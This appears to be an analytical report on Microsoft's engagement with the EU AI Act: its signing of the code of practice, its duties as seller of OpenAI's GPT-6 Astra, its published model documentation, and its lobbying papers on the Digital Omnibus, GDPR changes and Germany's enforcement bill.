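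Microsoft does not seem to have announced its signature of the code on the EU Policy Blog. Linde's last post listed there is from June 2025 and concerns accessibility. The corporate byline has no posts listed between 16 July and 22 October, and none of the posts tagged "EU" are about the code. Smith's post of 21 July, three days after his remark to Reuters, is titled *Unlocking data to advance European commerce and culture*. An announcement under another byline and tag might not appear in these lists. If there was none, Microsoft treated the code differently from the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, for which it published compliance notices.

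Microsoft and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories to the code of practice. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories. The Commission's list later had 21 companies, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter.

### Who is responsible for GPT-6 Astra?

Microsoft also sells models that other companies have trained. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026 through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, so it is close to the kind of model lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the systemic-risk rules.

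OpenAI is the provider because it developed the model and puts it on the market under its own name. If the model passes the Act's threshold for systemic risk, OpenAI also has the duties of Article 55. Selling the model through Foundry does not change this. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, for example, a developer that uploads its model to another company's online repository remains the provider. If OpenAI had built the model for Microsoft to sell under Microsoft's name, Microsoft would be the provider.

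As a distributor of the unchanged model, Microsoft has very few duties under the Act. The Act's duties for distributors concern high-risk AI systems, and a model needs at least a user interface to become a system. The law firm Freshfields observes that the Act has only a few specific rules on the commercial use of general-purpose models along the supply chain. Microsoft states in *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* that it is working to tell customers which third-party models in Foundry come with the required disclosures for AI-generated content. That is useful to customers, but it is a modest commitment from the seller of a model rated "Critical".

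Article 55 of the AI Act requires a model's provider to protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. When customers use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft owns that infrastructure, but the Act puts the duty on OpenAI alone. OpenAI can't easily meet this duty without Microsoft, so it presumably has to secure the protection by contract. In 2021, Microsoft asked lawmakers to give each duty to the party best suited to meet it, which in this case would be Microsoft.

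Microsoft's legal position changes if it builds the model into its own product. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company offering an application under its own name is the provider of that AI system, while the developer of the model inside remains the provider of the model. If Microsoft put GPT-6 Astra into Copilot, it would have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. OpenAI would have to give Microsoft enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and would keep its duties under Article 55.

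In January 2025, Crampton had raised the case of a company changing the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra with 9 × 10^25 operations, a figure invented for the example. Microsoft would become the provider of its own version only if it used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to make the changes. If it could not determine the original figure, it would use a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If its changes exceeded the applicable limit, Microsoft would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties of Article 55 for its version.

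Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that amount, and the Commission itself expected few modifications to reach the threshold. This benefited Microsoft, because its customers can go on adapting models in Foundry without becoming providers of them. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a change has made a model, because a small amount of further training can be enough to remove its safeguards.

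Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 is a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model that anyone may download and alter. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) published a summary of the training data for MAI-DS-R1, the kind of document the Act requires from providers. Microsoft's changes very probably took far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original, so it may have published more than it had to.

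### What Microsoft has published about its own models

Microsoft now regularly trains general-purpose models from scratch and sells them in the EU, which gives it all of a provider's duties for those models. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft was among the first companies to release a general-purpose model in the EU under the code. Microsoft published a data summary and a model card with the model, an image generator called MAI-Image-1.

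The data summaries follow a standard template. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) names the company's Irish subsidiary as the developer and gives 2 June 2026 as the release date, both in the EU and elsewhere. It says the model depends on a general-purpose model, MAI-Thinking-1, which was "coming soon to the EU". That entry doesn't explain why Microsoft released the dependent model in the EU first. In the *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary*, Microsoft ticks boxes for the kinds of data it used and says it chose them for "broad general-purpose coverage".

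Every provider has to publish such a summary, whether or not it has signed the code, so the summaries don't show that signing made Microsoft more open. The model cards are slightly better evidence, because the code requires signatories to keep documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, but only encourages them to make it public. Microsoft's public *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes how the model gradually turns random noise into a picture that matches the user's text.

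Outsiders have begun to grade these documents. In July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, examined the data summary for MAI-Image-2. Its *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gives the summary about 85 out of 100 for transparency and 82 for usefulness, but only 46 for the clarity of its general information section. These marks are decent, but they don't measure whether Microsoft has described its training data truthfully, because outsiders have no access to the data.

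Microsoft has also revised its rules for the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the February version of a document from 2025, sets thresholds in five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyberoperations
- advanced autonomy
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

All of these risks except advanced autonomy correspond to the four systemic risks that the code requires providers to assess in every case. Microsoft said in its transparency report that it had updated the framework partly to match "emerging regulatory requirements", and that it now discloses more about its testing and its use of outside evaluators. But it said the changes did not reflect a shift in operational policy.

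### Enforcement

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for new general-purpose models since August 2026, and it will be able to enforce them for older models from August 2027 (Malta's data protection authority, IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

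In late 2026 these powers therefore already cover Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Code-1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with each company responsible for its own models. Any fine would be for breaking the Act, since the code is not binding. A signatory that ignored the code would lose the easier way of proving its compliance and would have to convince the AI Office by other means. In its transparency report, Microsoft describes the Act as "moving into enforcement" but says it is still uncertain how regulators will interpret the new AI laws and when they will enforce them.

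## What does Microsoft ask for outside the blog, and does it match?

Microsoft counts blogs as lobbying in the EU Transparency Register, where companies declare what they spend on influencing the EU institutions. It says its estimate covers "white papers, media activities, blogs" and similar work. For July 2023 to June 2024 it declared between €7 million and €7.99 million, according to LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024), which republishes the register's data. It also declared 15 lobbyists, equivalent to 6.7 full-time jobs.

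The total includes events, sponsorship, staff outside Brussels who deal with the EU institutions, and fees to trade associations, law firms and consultancies. Five outside firms together received between €1.3 million and €1.8 million. Microsoft left out executives and experts who spend a tiny share of their time on lobbying. It gives one figure for 26 topics, from AI to taxation, so the amount spent on the AI Act is unknown.

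The Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. LobbyFacts counts 221 with Microsoft since December 2014, though it probably counts some twice. None of the meetings between January 2024 and mid-February 2025 has the AI Act as its stated subject, though several were about AI in elections and one about competition in AI. This is weak evidence that the Act didn't come up, because the Commission doesn't publish meetings with lower-level staff, who do much of the detailed work.

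Germany's register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government. Microsoft's German subsidiary declared lobbying spending of about €1.66 million for July 2024 to June 2025 and the equivalent of 0.93 full-time lobbyists, according to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). It named eight people who lobby for it, including Brad Smith. Adding this sum to the EU figure would be misleading because the years differ and work in Berlin on an EU law might count in both.

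The German register is the more useful of the two because it lists the dates, lengths and recipients of Microsoft's position papers. Of the 23 papers in the August 2026 entry, nine come under the AI Act, more than under any other heading. Microsoft sent them over fifteen months. In that period, the only EU Policy Blog post known to be about the Act is Natasha Crampton's from January 2025.

### Nine papers for Berlin

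Microsoft's stated aims on the AI Act are similar to those in its 2021 blog post. It wants a risk-based law and a sensible division of responsibility among the companies that develop models, provide AI systems or use them. It also asks for sensible requirements for foundation models, workable rules on watermarking (marking content as AI-made) and clear definitions of what the law covers.

These aims are a poor guide to the nine papers, because Microsoft still describes its work as following the negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, which ended in December 2023, a year before it sent the first paper on the list. The dates are a better guide. The chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* lists drafts of the code of practice on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

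| Sent | Pages | Recipient | What was happening in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2024 | 4 | Economy ministry | Six days before the second draft of the code |
| 10 February 2025 | 10 and 2 (two papers) | Economy ministry | A month before the third draft |
| 8 April 2025 | 5 | Economy ministry | Four weeks after the third draft |
| 6 June 2025 | 8 | Economy ministry | Five weeks before the final code |
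| 23 June 2025 | 3 | Economy ministry | Less than three weeks before the final code |
| 20 October 2025 | 5 | Digital ministry | A month before the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 March 2026 | 4 | Digital ministry | Negotiations on the Omnibus |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | Members of the Bundestag, digital ministry | Negotiations on the Omnibus |

Six of the nine papers went out while the experts were still writing the code. The timing of the April paper is the most suggestive. It went out after the third draft had opened what the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) called the last drafting round, while the experts were collecting comments for the final version. Berlin was a sensible place to lobby on the code because Germany, like every member state, sits on the AI Board, which had to assess it.

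But a paper's date doesn't show what it was about. The two papers from February 2025 came eight days after the Act's first bans took effect, and could just as well be about the bans. They could also be about which German authorities would enforce the Act, which Germany was deciding at the time.

### The AI part of the Digital Omnibus

The last three papers date from around the time of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission presented on 19 November 2025 as two proposals, one on data protection and other digital laws and one on the AI Act. Pressure for a delay had been building since the summer. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 heads of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused a general pause then, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised “grace period”*.

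In November the Commission proposed to delay only the duties for high-risk systems, because companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. Duties for listed uses such as recruitment would have begun six months after the Commission decided that the standards and other support were ready, and duties for safety parts of products twelve months after. Without that decision, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

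This arrangement gave companies a movable start date. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), slides it presented to the member states that December, opens with the question of why the Commission had not simply set new dates. Parliament and the Council then dropped the movable date and made the two final deadlines the fixed start dates. The amendment took effect in July 2026, six days before the duties for recruitment systems would have started. It gave providers of those systems another 16 months and makers of regulated products another 12.

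Other parts of the proposal also matter to Microsoft. The original Act requires companies to make sure their staff know enough about AI. *European Commission's Proposal to Revise the EU's AI Rules*, on the Inside Privacy blog, explains that the Commission wanted to shift this duty away from companies. (The blog belongs to Covington & Burling, one of the firms Microsoft paid for lobbying work in 2023–24.) The Commission also wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. One office in Brussels, instead of authorities in 27 countries, would then supervise a Microsoft assistant that ran on one of the company's own MAI models.

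In a guide that uses Microsoft's practical experience for its examples, CMS notes that the proposal left the Act's risk categories, bans and main duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models generally unchanged.

Microsoft's German lobby register entry does not mention asking for the delay. *EU-Digitalomnibus Vorschlag der EU-Kommission* (Lobbyregister, 2026) lists only data protection, electronic privacy and transfers of data abroad as Microsoft's aims for the Digital Omnibus. Microsoft's papers of October 2025 and March 2026 may have raised the timetable, but the register does not summarize them. The clearest public hint that Microsoft wanted a delay is Linde's remark in July 2025 that the Act would benefit from simplification.

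### What the associations asked for

Trade associations spoke more openly about the AI part of the Omnibus. Microsoft declared BSA among its affiliations in the EU register, and its German entry lists Bitkom and eco, two digital industry associations. It funds such groups and, by its own account in the German register, helps draft their position papers. But an association needs a position that all its members can accept, so its requests are not necessarily Microsoft's.

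On the day the package came out, BSA called it a "constructive first step" and said more work lay ahead (*Digital Omnibus Moves EU Digital Regulation in the Right Direction*). In a 28 January 2026 paper on the AI part, BSA again welcomed the simplification and supported changes to make the Act clearer and more proportionate (BSA, 2026). This is close to Linde's language, though "proportionate" usually means lighter duties as well as clearer ones.

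eco wanted authorities across the EU to judge similar AI systems by the same standards. It asked that the AI Office also enforce the Act's transparency duties, and warned against central and national authorities competing over the same cases. On the code of practice, Bitkom (2025) saw a chance of legal certainty in the final text, but complained of broad and vaguely worded duties to check for risks and of too much bureaucracy. Microsoft signed the code three weeks later without repeating those complaints.

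CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies in Brussels, made the most specific requests. It wanted the law to drop the moving start date, which it said left businesses in legal uncertainty, and to set the two final deadlines as fixed dates. It also asked for the law to state that the extra time covered every high-risk system put on the market before those dates, and for more time to meet the transparency duties.

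The fixed dates match the law as adopted, but this evidence doesn't show that Microsoft influenced them. CCIA is not on the long list of associations and other groups that Microsoft declared in the EU register for 2023–24. CCIA Europe's own influence is also uncertain, because the Commission had already proposed both dates as final deadlines.

### The case against delay

The postponement harms the people whom the high-risk rules should protect. Suppose a company uses a program in March 2027 that wrongly marks down job applicants with gaps in their CVs, many of them mothers. Under the original timetable, the provider of a new program would already have had to test it for such faults and design it so that a person could oversee it. Under the amended Act, these duties start in December 2027. Equality and data protection law still apply, but an applicant would first have to find out that the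 program was at fault.

Delay also rewards companies that did nothing to prepare, because they get another 16 months while firms that spent money to be ready by August 2026 get nothing for it. Consumer organisations made a related point in BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), asking lawmakers to keep a level playing field for European businesses along with strong consumer protection.

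The best answer to these objections is that a duty without standards is hard to meet and enforce, and that companies might have spent the time on paperwork that the standards then made useless. That justifies some delay, but it is less clear that it justifies a fixed 16 months even if the standards arrive early. The Commission's moving date would have handled that case better than the fixed date that replaced it.

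Liberties, a network of European civil liberties groups, objected to the wider project in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*. It criticised a proposal to free companies with up to 750 employees from keeping many records of how they use personal data, because the exemption would depend on a company's size. Microsoft is far too large to qualify. But Liberties directly disagrees with Microsoft about the ePrivacy Directive's rule on access to people's devices, known mainly for cookie banners. Liberties defended the rule as a foundation of digital rights in the EU.

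### Microsoft on personal data and AI training

Microsoft gave its views on the data-protection half of the Omnibus in a two-page paper dated 30 January 2026. Microsoft (2026) wrote that the proposals would mostly "clarify, rather than rewrite" the GDPR, which it considered largely fit for purpose.

Two of the proposals directly concern how companies train AI. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and a developer that collects billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned on them for consent. Developers therefore rely on "legitimate interests", which allows the use of personal data unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. The Commission proposed stating in the GDPR that companies can rely on this basis to develop and operate AI. Microsoft welcomed the intention and said the text aimed to put existing guidance from the data protection authorities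 into law, but it worried that lawmakers might adopt something stricter than that guidance.

The other proposal concerns sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or sexual orientation, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use. If a patient describes her depression on a public forum, a developer may collect the page along with millions of others without knowing what it contains. The Commission proposed an exception for such cases, with safeguards. Microsoft supported it and agreed that the safeguards should be solid, but wanted the wording to stay flexible because a fixed list could become too restrictive or outdated.

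Microsoft has a point, since methods for filtering training data change quickly, but a flexible duty is also harder to enforce. An authority could check whether Microsoft had used a filter named in the law, but if the law only required suitable measures, the two sides could argue for years over what was suitable. Microsoft can afford a long dispute better than the patient can.

The rest of the paper contains both praise and requests:

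- Microsoft supported a definition of scientific research that includes commercial projects. It wanted to make sure that research need not have the public good as its "sole" aim.
- It liked the idea of EU-wide clarity on when companies must assess the privacy risks of a project, but wanted the methods and templates for these assessments to stay non-binding.
- It called the changes to electronic privacy too timid and wanted most of the ePrivacy Directive merged into the GDPR. Companies should also need no consent to use data on a person's device for fighting fraud or for related software updates.
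- It doubted that browsers could handle people's consent choices for all websites, as the Commission proposed. Microsoft would have to build the mechanism into Edge.
- It regretted that the package did nothing to simplify transfers of personal data out of the EU, which matter a great deal to an American cloud company.

Microsoft also said that before the package came out, it had mainly asked for more consistent GDPR enforcement and simpler ePrivacy rules. By that account, the proposals on AI training were not among its main requests, although they would benefit Microsoft, which trains its own models.

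### Remote inspections in Germany

Microsoft's bluntest recent paper, dated February 2026, is about the German government's bill for enforcing the AI Act. Germany needed a law to name the enforcement authorities and set out their powers. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that most of those powers came from EU law, but objected to five things that Germany had added or left open.

The first was remote access. The bill would let authorities inspect and test AI systems remotely through programming interfaces, which computer systems use to exchange data. Microsoft warned that this could disrupt live services and expose unrelated data. It asked that authorities coordinate with the operator beforehand, agree on limits and use secure connections.

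The request for secure connections is easy to grant, but advance coordination would weaken the inspections. The authorities' powers come from the EU's general law on product checks and include unannounced inspections and buying samples under a false identity. The AI Act already allows authorities to use these powers remotely. Unannounced inspections let them see the product that customers get. A provider that knows when the authority will test its recruitment program could prepare a version that behaves better than the one customers use.

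Microsoft's second objection was that authorities could demand documents and data wherever they are stored, which might conflict with the laws of other countries. Under the AI Act, authorities can also see training data and, in some cases, source code. Microsoft wanted rules on how authorities protect this material and what they may use it for. European customers have a similar complaint about Microsoft, because the American Cloud Act lets US authorities demand data that the company stores abroad.

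Its third objection seems the strongest, and authorities would lose little by accepting it. The bill let them bring in outside helpers for technical work but set no standards for the helpers' qualifications, security checks or handling of data. Because these helpers might see trade secrets or customers' data, Microsoft asked that they have the same obligations as the authority's own staff.

Microsoft also feared that several authorities would investigate the same provider at once. The bill gave full powers to the Federal Network Agency, the financial regulator BaFin, German state authorities and others, while a coordination centre could only advise them. Microsoft proposed that one authority take the lead when a provider works across several sectors.

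Finally, Microsoft objected that BaFin's orders would take effect immediately, even if the provider challenged them in court. If BaFin ordered a provider to withdraw a program that banks use to assess loan applicants, the banks would lose it before a judge had looked at the case. Microsoft wanted orders to take effect immediately only when there was a real and immediate danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. Unfair refusals of credit might well count as such a danger, but the provider could contest that too, and under Microsoft's proposal the program might stay in use during the challenge.

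### Clear duties or lighter ones?

On one reading of this record, Microsoft has since 2021 consistently wanted a law that defines each company's responsibilities. Microsoft's aims in the German register support this reading, as do its requests for a lead authority in Germany and for more certainty about data transfers, and none of these requires lowering a standard.

Several of Microsoft's other requests don't fit a wish only for clear rules, because they would make the rules easier on providers without making them clearer. Microsoft asked for flexible safeguards for sensitive data and non-binding templates for privacy assessments, though a fixed list of safeguards and a binding template would tell it exactly what to do. It also asked for advance coordination of remote inspections and slower enforcement by BaFin.

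Critics could conclude that Microsoft supports regulation in public and works for lighter rules in private. Its autumn 2023 papers are good evidence for that, because in them Microsoft opposed duties that Smith's public post did not mention. Its two 2026 papers are weaker evidence, because Microsoft had already asked for less prescriptive rules in its 2021 blog post and anyone can read the papers in the German register. But Microsoft has not mentioned them on the blog, so someone who followed only the blog would not know that it objects to how Germany wants to inspect AI systems.

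The two readings are compatible if Microsoft wants firm boundaries between its own duties and those of others, and freedom in how it meets its own. This explains most of what it has asked for since 2021, both in public and in direct lobbying. The position is ordinary for a large supplier, but individual requests can still be harmful, as the one on remote inspections shows.

Smith's call in October 2026 for global AI safety rules fits the same pattern. Microsoft had already declared this aim in Berlin, where it sent the Chancellery a 99-page paper on international AI governance in July 2024. According to Lobbyregister, Microsoft wants governments to act together against dangers such as the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and to make their national rules compatible. Such rules would address some of the gravest risks of AI and spare Microsoft from meeting different requirements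 in every country. They would not have to cover the recruitment programs and loan assessments that the AI Act's high-risk rules address.
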